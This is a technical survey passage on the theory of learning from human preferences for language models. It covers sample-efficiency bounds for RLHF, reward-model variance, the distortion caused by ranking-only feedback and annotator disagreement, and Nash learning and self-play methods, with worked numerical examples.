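*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple method needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to get within ε of the best objective value, and that its total regret over T rounds grows as log T. In each round, the method draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a comparison, refits the rewards to all the data, and adopts the target policy for the fitted rewards. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the corresponding rates for ordinary reinforcement learning are 1/ε² and √T. Earlier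 research had reached the 1/ε and log T rates for learners that see rewards directly, so with the penalty, both kinds of feedback have the same rates.

The method is greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertain responses. It needs none because the penalty prevents any response's probability from falling too far below its reference probability. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target gives each response at least exp(−1/beta) times its reference probability, so the learner keeps sampling every response the reference policy would produce.

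This protection weakens quickly as beta falls. The regret bound contains the factor exp(1/beta), which is 2.7 when beta is 1 and 22,000 when beta is 0.1. The assumption that no two rewards differ by more than 1 also keeps the problem that Chen and colleagues raise from appearing. Under that assumption, no response wins more than 73% of its comparisons, so even a comparison with a weak partner is informative.

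Finding the best response can take far fewer comparisons than learning the target's exact probabilities. If each of 21 independent judges is right 73% of the time, the majority picks the wrong response about 1.1% of the time. With 41 judges, the error rate is 0.08%. Kang (2026) proves a similar result for fitted reward functions in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. If a user takes only the response with the highest fitted reward, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ε requires on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 then takes about twice as many comparisons, rather than the 100 times as many required under the 1/ε rate that Wu and colleagues give for the full policy.

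Kang's theorem assumes that, under every reward function the learner considers possible, the best response to each prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. This assumption fails when the two best responses have nearly equal rewards, even though choosing the wrong one would lower the reward only slightly.

### How many responses the model must generate

Richer feedback doesn't help if the model never writes a good response. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the responses that a learner draws separately from the rewards it asks for. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must draw at least on the order of

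min{ C, exp(R/beta) }

responses, where R is again the reward range and C is the coverage coefficient from the REBEL guarantee, here the largest ratio of a response's target probability to its reference probability.

The learner doesn't have to query the reward of all these responses. The number of reward queries can depend on the number of features and the required precision, without depending on C. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm keeps this number low by drawing many responses from the reference policy and selecting informative ones to score. By contrast, the version of DPO that simply samples from its current policy may have to query as many responses as the bound requires it to draw.

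These results assume that the learner receives scores, but the main algorithms use scores for only two responses to each prompt, and Foster and colleagues note that they can easily be adapted to use comparisons of the two instead. The lower bound holds even when the scores are noiseless, so exact reward values can't make up for a reference policy that rarely produces good responses.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that learns to select from a model's responses without changing the model. In training, the learner sees groups of k responses, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It must then pick an acceptable response from a new group. If at least a fraction γ of the model's responses are acceptable, a group of (1/γ) × log(1/ε) responses contains an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ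 = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, that is 23 responses.

Whether the learner can succeed with a finite amount of data depends on the set of reward functions it considers possible. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension as the largest number of pairs of responses for which the set allows every combination of winners. With three pairs, each of the eight combinations must match some reward function in the set that accepts every winner and rejects every loser. The learner can succeed if and only if this dimension is finite. Although the labels are reward values, this condition depends only on which response in each pair is better. Their method trains a pairwise comparator and runs a tournament between the candidates.

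### Equal rankings, different training speeds

The remaining count is the number of optimisation steps. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

Suppose that two reward models score four responses:

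| Response | Reference probability | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| D | about one in a million | 1 | 1 |

Both reward models rank the responses in the same order and have the same range of rewards. A policy-gradient update weights each response by how far its reward is from the average. The first model gives almost the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to generate, so its initial updates to A, B and C are 30 times smaller than the second model's. Best-of-N uses only the order, so it would return the same response with either model.

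Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the rewards over the policy's own responses. In the example, it is about 900 times lower for the first model. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times lower raises this minimum tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly later. The true reward rises slowly too, because the policy hardly moves.

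A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that misorders nearly every pair. For any starting policy, there is a pair of such models where training with the accurate one takes arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward. The inaccurate model separates the responses that matter early in training but misorders most of the rest. This theorem covers policies that can adjust each response separately, and both theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps.

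Razin and colleagues also trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters with policy-gradient methods that estimate the gradient from samples. They found that reward variance affected training speed here too. In some cases, training on a learned reward model with higher variance led to better results than training on the true reward.

The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. If another language model wrote D a tenth of the time, the first reward model's variance would rise from about 0.0001 to 0.09. Razin and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell from a reward model's accuracy alone how well it will train a policy, and that they also need to consider which language model it will train.

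## How far rankings alone can fall short of the best policy

When a network can't improve its answers to every prompt, the best policy depends on how much each improvement is worth, which a ranking does not show. Suppose a coding model could either stop deleting the user's files by mistake on one prompt or choose clearer variable names on another. The new answer ranks higher in both cases, so further rankings of the same answers would not show which improvement is worth more.

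### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can use rankings of responses alone, however many it sees, to pick the best available policy for every set of policies a network might be able to reach and every consistent preference between whole policies.

The proof uses only two policies, P1 and P2, which give the same answers except on two prompts. P1 is better on the first prompt and P2 on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers P1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers P2. Both supply the same rankings, so the algorithm must return the same policy to both, and one of them gets the worse policy.

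Whitfill and Slocum count REBEL and ODPO among the methods the theorem covers, although both use the sizes of reward gaps. The theorem applies to them when the gaps come from a reward model fitted to rankings. The theorem assumes the data record only which response is better, so it leaves out what a learner could infer from how often people choose each one. It also doesn't show how much the disappointed developer loses, which could be very little.

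### Measuring the loss

In 2006, Procaccia and Rosenschein defined distortion to measure how badly an election can turn out when voters submit only rankings. The measure comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable expected utility to the utility achieved from rankings alone, where utility means reward that can't be negative. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means the result may be only half as good as the best achievable.

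In the coding example, suppose each policy's utility is the value of its improvement. A learner that always picks the same policy may gain 1 when it could have gained 1,000. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two, its expected gain is the average of their values, which is at least half the larger one, so its distortion is at most 2. With m options, picking uniformly at random guarantees an expected utility of at least 1/m of the best. Rankings are useful to the extent that they let a learner guarantee more than this.

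### Prompts as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) work out how large the distortion can be for a language model. They assume that a model acquires all its skills before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only changes which skill the model applies to each prompt. As evidence, they cite findings that models show reasoning habits before fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

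In this account, a network sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories, then assigns each category a skill or a random mix of skills. Training can change the sorting and the assignment but can't add skills. There are far more prompts than categories, so many prompts have to share a skill even when different skills would suit them better.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election with several districts. The prompts are the voters, the skills are the candidates, and each category is a district that elects one winner for all its voters. The learner also chooses the district boundaries, from among the sortings that the network can represent. Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner can find out, without error, which of any two skills produces the better response to any prompt.

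In their simplest example, the network can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same skill for all of them. These utilities fit the example:

| Skill | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Skill C is a compromise. It is not the best skill for any prompt, and it ranks below A on two out of three prompts, but it has the highest total utility.

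Reinforcement learning from human feedback would choose A here. If it compares every pair equally often and fits one reward to each skill, the rewards rank the skills in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot, so A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2.

Another voting rule might choose C, but the same rankings could come from utilities that make C a bad choice. If C were worth 0.1 on each prompt, the rankings would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the best skill.

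### The size of the worst case

For a model with m skills, Zhao and colleagues prove that any method that learns from noiseless rankings has a distortion of at least order √m. This holds even if the skills' utilities add up to 1 on every prompt, which keeps the stakes from differing much between prompts. They compare the learner with the best policy that the same network could reach given the exact utilities, so the loss comes from the missing information and not from the network's limits alone.

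The argument is easiest to follow for a network that has 100 skills and must use the same skill probabilities on every prompt. Suppose the prompts fall into ten equal groups. Skill 1 ranks first on every prompt in group 1, skill 2 ranks first in group 2, and so on, with the remaining skills in a fixed order below. Any mix the learner chooses gives at least one of the first ten skills a probability of 0.1 or less. Suppose this is skill 7.

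The following utilities fit the rankings and are bad for the learner. On the prompts in group 7, skill 7 is worth almost 1 and the others are worth almost nothing. On all other prompts, every skill is worth about 0.01. Always using skill 7 gives an average utility of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

but the learner, which uses skill 7 at most a tenth of the time, gets no more than

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

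The ratio is about 5.7. With m skills and √m groups, it is about √m/2.

A network that can sort prompts into categories might separate the groups. To prevent this, the proof assigns prompts to groups at random. With enough prompts, every sorting that the network can represent leaves nearly the same mix of groups in each category, so the argument above applies within each category. Ignoring constants, this requires more than m times the sum of the number of categories and the logarithm of the number of possible sortings.

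Another of their theorems allows noisy comparisons. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, in which utilities u and u′ give

probability of choosing the first response = u / (u + u′)

Here the distortion is at least of order m, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is worse even though the learner has more information, because this theorem makes a weaker assumption about utilities. They lie between 0 and 1, but their total can differ from prompt to prompt.

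Under this formula, choice frequencies determine only the ratios between utilities. Dividing all the utilities on a prompt by 1,000 leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the learner can't tell an important prompt from a trivial one. In the proof, one group of prompts is important and the rest are trivial. The important group is the one whose best skill the learner uses least. Since picking skills at random already guarantees 1/m of the best utility, knowing the frequencies barely helps in the worst case. If the utilities on each prompt also had to add up to 1, as in the theorem for noiseless rankings, their ratios would determine them exactly and the loss would disappear.

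### A test with backtracking

Zhao and colleagues think backtracking, in which a model goes back to check or redo a step, is a real example of a compromise skill. It makes most answers longer without improving them, but it sometimes corrects a wrong one. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers to ten reasoning problems, and found that most of it served no purpose. A model that can't detect when backtracking is needed will backtrack either too often or too rarely.

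They then tested whether an annotator would mark answers down for backtracking. They took 50 problems from the mathematics dataset MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each. They discarded the wrong answers and, where they could, paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the better answer in each pair. It received either detailed instructions, modelled on those for InstructGPT's annotators, or a short request to pick the better solution.

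The table shows how often the judge preferred the backtracking answer, then how often it preferred the direct one. These two figures don't always add up to 100%.

| Answers in each pair | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Detailed | 41%, 52% | 22%, 78% |
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Short | 30%, 70% | 6%, 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 44%, 56% | 28%, 72% |
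| Shortest of each kind | Short | 30%, 70% | 22%, 78% |

Some of the preference for direct answers is a preference for short ones. On MATH with short instructions, backtracking answers won 6% of the time when the pairs differed most in length and 22% when Zhao and colleagues chose the shortest answer of each kind. The samples also seem small. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but the percentages fit 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 from MATH. If so, a result of 44% against 56% is 12 pairs against 15, which could easily be chance. The results for MATH are clearer. Zhao and colleagues did not test human annotators or train a model on these preferences to see whether it backtracked less.

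The test also leaves out cases where backtracking helps, because both answers in every pair are correct. Suppose a judge always picks a right answer over a wrong one, and picks the backtracking answer 22% of the time when both are right or both are wrong. If backtracking raises a model's success rate from 60% to 70%, and the two answers succeed or fail independently, the backtracking answer wins only 40% of comparisons. Training on those comparisons would discourage backtracking even though it solves more problems. If backtracking raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, it wins 52% of comparisons, and training would encourage it.

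Zhao and colleagues suggest having annotators declare a tie unless one answer is much better. Two correct answers would then tie, and backtracking would gain whenever it produced a right answer in place of a wrong one. They note that this works only for tasks where a coarse measure of success, such as right or wrong, is enough. Developers could also tell annotators to reward backtracking, but they would have to know in advance that it was useful.

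### Objections to the bounds

The theorems describe the worst case, and their proofs use utilities that are as bad as possible for the learner. Assigning prompts to groups at random makes the best skill for each prompt unpredictable. In practice, prompts that need the same skill often share a feature that a network can learn to recognise, such as a block of code or an equation. If the network could treat every prompt separately and there were no penalty, noiseless rankings would be enough to find the best policy.

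Zhao and colleagues answer that no real network has a separate skill for every prompt, and that a model often can't tell at the start whether a mathematics problem needs careful checking. This is a good reason to expect some loss. But a loss of order √m also requires the large utilities to fall on exactly the prompts the learner handles badly, and Zhao and colleagues give no evidence about how often that happens.

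Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with 100 skills raises the best average to 1.109 and the learner's average to 1.019. The distortion falls from 5.7 to 1.09, although the best policy and the learner's shortfall of 0.09 stay the same. A large distortion can therefore correspond to a small loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

Noise in people's choices is the most important way around the bounds. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula, enough repeated comparisons reveal the utility differences, and the learner can find the best policy despite the network's limits.

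Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise reliably indicates how strong a preference is, especially for reasoning. They also repeat Wang and colleagues' point that the learner must know the formula in advance. Their theorem about linear scores strengthens this point, because the two formulas can fit exactly the same choices. If the logistic formula fits with utilities r, the linear one fits with utilities exp(r). A 73% preference means a utility gap of 1 under the logistic formula but a utility ratio of 2.7 under the linear one, which could be 0.27 against 0.1 or 0.0027 against 0.001. More choices of the same kind would not show which formula is right, so the learner needs other evidence about how much the improvements are worth, such as scores.

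### Adding a few scores

A learner that already has rankings does not need a score for every response. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies elections in which the organiser knows each voter's full ranking of m candidates and can also ask voters how much they value some of them. If the organiser asks every voter to score her top k candidates and elects the one with the highest total, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/k. With 100 candidates and ten questions per voter, this bound is 10.9.

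The organiser can do much better by spreading the questions over the ranking. With cut-offs that halve each time, the method works as follows:

1. Ask the voter to score her favourite candidate.
2. Find the last candidate in her ranking who is worth at least half as much. The organiser can do this by binary search, asking about the middle of the remaining list and discarding half of it each time.
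3. Repeat the search for a quarter of the favourite's score, an eighth, and so on, down to 1/m.
4. Give all the candidates between two cut-offs the score of the lowest one among them, and count those below the last cut-off as zero.
5. Add up the estimates from all voters and elect the candidate with the highest total.

With 1,024 candidates there are ten cut-offs, each of which takes about ten questions, so each voter answers about 100 questions instead of 1,024. The estimates never exceed the true values. Above the last cut-off, the true value is at most twice the estimate. Below it, each candidate is worth less than 1/m as much as the voter's favourite, where m is the number of candidates. Added up across voters, a candidate's values below the cut-off can't exceed the winner's estimated total, because the voters' scores for their favourites are divided among m candidates, so at least one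 candidate gets 1/m or more of their sum. The best candidate's true total is therefore at most three times the winner's, however many candidates there are.

Amanatidis and colleagues prove that, in general, order log² m questions per voter are enough to keep the distortion below a constant. With order log m questions, their method has a distortion of order √m. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) proves that any deterministic method with a fixed number k of questions per voter has a distortion of at least order m^(1/k), so with two questions it still grows at least as fast as √m. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) points out that the guarantees of Amanatidis and colleagues do not require each voter's utilities to add up to the same total. The scores therefore also show which voters have most at stake.

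Zhao and colleagues recommend the same remedy for language models, with prompts as the voters. The estimates are constructed separately for each prompt, so the argument still holds when a network sorts prompts into categories. But the questions must be asked again for every prompt. Using logarithms to base 2, log² m is about 44 for 100 responses and 9 for eight, so with only eight responses it would be easier to score them all. A developer could reduce the work by scoring responses to a random sample of prompts, since the aim is to maximise an average over prompts.

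Amanatidis and colleagues show that if every score is within a constant factor of the true value, the distortion is still bounded by a constant, though a larger one. They also give a version with yes-or-no questions, such as whether one candidate is worth at least four times as much as another. It needs the same number of questions, up to a constant factor, but it assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

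### When annotators disagree

The losses described so far would arise even if all annotators agreed. If their preferences differ, learning from comparisons can cause a further loss on a single prompt, and a more flexible network would not remove it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has her own utilities, between 0 and 1, and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards equal to c times her utilities. A larger c means more consistent choices. The aim is to maximise average utility across people. With enough repeated answers from a single person, the distortion would be 1. But if there are many people and each answers only one question, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

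(c/2) × [1 + exp(−c)] / [1 − exp(−c)]

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 when c is 1, 2.5 when c is 5, and 5 when c is 10.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose that c is 5 and that a fifth of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses A over another response 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons overall, as do the other responses. The learner therefore can't identify A, however many people provide comparisons. But A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other response.

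The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but its effect on the vote share is only about four times as large, because the logistic function flattens out. If the probability rose linearly with the utility difference, the vote share would reflect the difference in average utility, and the loss would disappear.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO have higher distortion than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of both methods is at least about c when c is large. With a limit on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in c if the responses people compare differ greatly from those the reference policy generates. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average, reaches the minimum.

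Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Target probability for the average reward | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
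| DPO's probability | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The last two rows assume a beta of 1 and a reference policy that gives each length the same probability. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO slightly favours it. Comparisons can therefore overrate a compromise, although they underrated one in the example with three prompts.

Which response DPO favours can also depend on which responses people compared. In another example, three responses have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4 across two types of reader. Shirali and colleagues find that DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the responses in the data, but ranks the first above the second when the third makes up 4%. This reversal happens even with unlimited data and a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses.

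Knowing who made each choice can reduce the loss. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons by the same person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead lets the policy give different responses to different groups of users, identified from information such as their account settings. In the worst case, each group has the same minimum distortion as a whole population. But if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

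Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They trained their method on one simulated comparison per person and measured the result on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which served everyone from the same mix of coffees.

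## Goals that comparisons alone can define

A developer can choose a goal that depends only on how often one response beats another, instead of aiming for a high average reward. Comparisons then contain all the information the learner needs, but the resulting policy may not have the highest average reward.

### Beating a fixed opponent

The simplest goal that comparisons alone can define is a high win rate against a fixed opponent. IPO combines this goal with a KL penalty. Let w(y) be the probability that a judge prefers response y to a random response from the opponent. A learner can use w as an ordinary reward and estimate it by counting wins, without knowing a link function.

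If judgements are noiseless and the opponent is the reference policy, each response beats exactly those that rank below it. A policy's win rate is therefore its expected quantile reward, apart from ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the w values for A, B and C in the example are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9.

A higher win rate can come with a lower average reward. The table compares four policies when A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and C has a reward of either 3 or 10.

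| Policy | Win rate over the reference policy | Average reward if C is worth 3 | Average reward if C is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Half A, half C | 57.5% | 1.5 | 5 |
| Always B | 65% | 1 | 1 |
| Always C | 90% | 3 | 10 |

If C has a reward of 10, switching from the reference policy to always answering B raises the win rate from 50% to 65% but lowers the average reward from 2.3 to 1. Always answering C maximises both, so the two goals conflict only when the learner cannot reach that policy, for example because its network shares weights between prompts.

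The same conflict can arise when comparisons are noisy and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. The policy must make the first response twice as probable as the second. If it never uses the third response, it gives the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, for an average reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third response has an average reward of 0.69, yet it beats the other policy 50.5% of the time. The second response's large lead adds a lot to the average reward but little to the win rate, because a probability can't exceed 1.

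Which policy is better also depends on the opponent, even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose that judgements are noiseless and the learner must choose between always answering B and an even mix of A and C. Against an opponent that always answers A, the first policy has a win rate of 100% and the second 75%. Against one that always answers C, the win rates are 0% and 25%.

### The von Neumann winner

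To avoid choosing an opponent, a learner can look for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to work on voting from the 1960s onwards, where it is also called the minimax winner. Voting theorists also call it a maximal lottery.

If one response beats every other more than half the time, the von Neumann winner always gives that response. Otherwise it may have to mix several, as when A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each response then loses every time to one of the others. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

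The solution is to give each response one third of the time. Against an opponent that always answers A, this policy wins when it answers C, ties when it answers A and loses when it answers B, so its win rate is 50%. The same holds against an opponent that always answers B or always answers C, and therefore against any mix of the three responses.

No other mix works. Suppose the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent that always answers A wins with probability b, loses with probability c and otherwise ties, so it wins no more often than it loses only if b ≤ c. The same argument for opponents that always answer B or always answer C gives c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so all three probabilities must be equal.

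Munos and colleagues describe a group whose preferences form a less extreme cycle. It contains three types of people, each with a firm preference in only one pair and a random choice in the other two. If 35% always prefer A to B, 35% always prefer B to C, and 30% always prefer C to A, then A beats B and B beats C 67.5% of the time each, and C beats A 65% of the time. The von Neumann winner gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. If people compare every pair equally often, a reward model gives A a slightly higher reward than the others, so without a penalty the best policy for that model always answers A. If the third group were slightly larger than the other two, the reward model would give C the highest reward instead, but the von Neumann winner would hardly change.

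In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) also warn that tiny differences in fitted rewards can lead a policy to serve only half of a divided population. The von Neumann winner doesn't prevent this when there are only two responses. If 51% of people prefer A to B, always answering A is the only policy that no other policy beats, however much the other 49% dislike it.

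Swamy and colleagues note that, if a reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. This is true when the policy can always give the best response, but it fails for restricted policies, as the example with rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69 shows.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues begin by training a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people would choose the first response. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't give each response a single score, so it can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and a perfect network, its prediction for one pair also doesn't depend on which other pairs people compared.

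They then treat learning as a game between two players, each of whom chooses a policy and wants its responses to win. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, and without a penalty that policy is a von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, so the first player's payoff is

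probability that π beats π′ − beta × KL(π ‖ ref) + beta × KL(π′ ‖ ref)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. At the equilibrium, the policy π* must be the best reply to itself. By the formula for the target policy, with win rates as rewards, it satisfies

π*(y) proportional to ref(y) × exp( w*(y)/beta )

where w*(y) is the probability that y beats a response from π* itself. For the noiseless cycle, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the equilibrium is about 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23 when beta is 1. When beta is 0.1, it is about 0.38, 0.28 and 0.35, and it approaches equal thirds as beta goes to zero. The penalty also softens the result for two responses. If 51% of people prefer A, the reference policy is evenly split and beta is 0.1, A gets a probability of 52.5% instead of 100%.

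Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward, because the win rates change with the policy. If the policy gives A too often, C wins more often and becomes more probable. B then gains from the extra Cs, and A gains from the extra Bs. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it, even if its average over time gets close.

The method that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, prevents this by training against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. Each round has two steps, where η is the step size:

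1. Form the mixture m(y), proportional to π(y)^(1 − η × beta) × ref(y)^(η × beta).
2. Set the new policy proportional to m(y) × exp(η × probability that y beats m).

The first step pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, and the second raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture. With a step size that shrinks in a set way, Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the KL divergence from the current policy to the equilibrium is at most

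8 / [ beta² × (T + 1) ]

This bound guarantees a divergence of 0.1 after about 80 rounds when beta is 1 and 8,000 when beta is 0.1. It applies to the latest policy, so the developer need not store and average the earlier ones. The proof assumes that the learner knows every win probability and can set every response's probability exactly. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that drawing exact samples from such a mixture is difficult in practice, so implementations have to approximate it.

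Munos and colleagues tested a policy-gradient version on text summarisation. They varied the opponent during training and used a larger language model, PaLM 2, to judge the results. For comparison, they trained a model by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

| Opponent during training | Win rate over the starting model | Win rate over the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
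| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

The policy that trained against the starting model beat that model less often than the other two policies did. This may be because a policy has little left to learn from an opponent once it wins nearly every comparison. The experiment doesn't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two approaches used different learned models as judges and Munos and colleagues did not tune each method's settings. They present the results as a demonstration that Nash learning can work. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) has since applied the same kind of game to image generators.

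### Self-play with one policy

A common way to solve a two-player game is to train two policies against each other, but this takes twice the memory and can be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two identical learners that start from the same policy face the same problem and make the same updates, so the developer can drop one of them.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) draws several trajectories from the current policy and has a judge compare every pair. Each trajectory's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy.

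When the judgements follow one noiseless ranking, the win shares are evenly spaced, like GOPO's advantages. If the learner samples A, B and C once each from the noiseless cycle, each wins one of its two comparisons, so none gains an advantage. If it samples A twice and the others once each, C wins two of its three comparisons, while B wins one. The update then makes C more likely and B less likely.

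Regret here is the policy's total shortfall over T rounds compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all T policies comes within 2 × regret/T of a von Neumann winner, so if regret grows as √T, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Unlike the guarantee for Nash-MD, this one covers the average policy, and the latest policy may still cycle instead of converging.

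Swamy and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks where one reward explained the preferences, SPO needed fewer samples than methods that repeatedly fit a reward model. When they randomly flipped some of the preferences, the two approaches did about equally well. When they combined the preferences of several groups into a cycle, SPO consistently found the von Neumann winner, while the reward-model approach always settled on a single choice.

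Wang and colleagues show how to find a von Neumann winner in problems with many steps by using existing algorithms for games. The task is easiest when people's preferences depend only on the final state. Each player can then independently run a standard algorithm for rewards that change.

### Average utility at the equilibrium

If people's choices are noisy in a known way, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with every alternative must also achieve a certain average utility. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that Nash learning reaches the minimum distortion.

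As before, a larger c means more consistent choices. For one person who values two responses at u and v, the logistic function s satisfies

probability of choosing the first − ½ ≤ (c/4) × u − [s(c) − ½] × v

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people and over the responses of two policies. Let the first policy be the Nash policy and the second the one with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives

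highest average utility / Nash policy's average utility ≤ (c/4) / [s(c) − ½]

This is the same number as the lower bound in the previous section. Gölz and colleagues illustrate it with people who choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. Then c is about 4.6, and the Nash policy achieves at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of the highest average utility. The bound holds however the compared pairs are sampled, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. It also holds under a KL limit if the Nash policy is compared with the best policy within the same limit.

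Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at most the square of this bound when the two responses in each comparison are independent draws. That is 6.4 when c is 5, compared with 2.5 for Nash learning. A KL limit can make their performance much worse. The following numbers fit an example that Gölz and colleagues use in their proof, with c at 10:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 99.9% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
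| Utility for the other 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Wins against Z | 0.06% | 0.10% | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons include Z. The reward model then gives Y a higher reward than X, because Y beats Z slightly more often than X does. This mistake would hardly matter if the KL limit allowed the policy to answer Z, but if the reference policy almost never writes Z, the policy has to choose mainly between X and Y. RLHF picks Y, whose average utility is about a hundredth of X's. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between X and Y, which X wins 73% of the time. If the two responses in each pair are not independent draws, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large.

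The guarantee for Nash learning weakens as people's choices become more consistent. As c grows, the bound increases roughly as c/2, and it is infinite when choices are noiseless. With noiseless choices, a response that every judge slightly prefers wins as often as one that every judge strongly prefers.

The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population. In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, which used noiseless comparisons, Nash learning gave the population a higher average utility than serving the four coffees equally often, but gave several subgroups a lower one. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.12 with equal servings and was higher under Nash learning.

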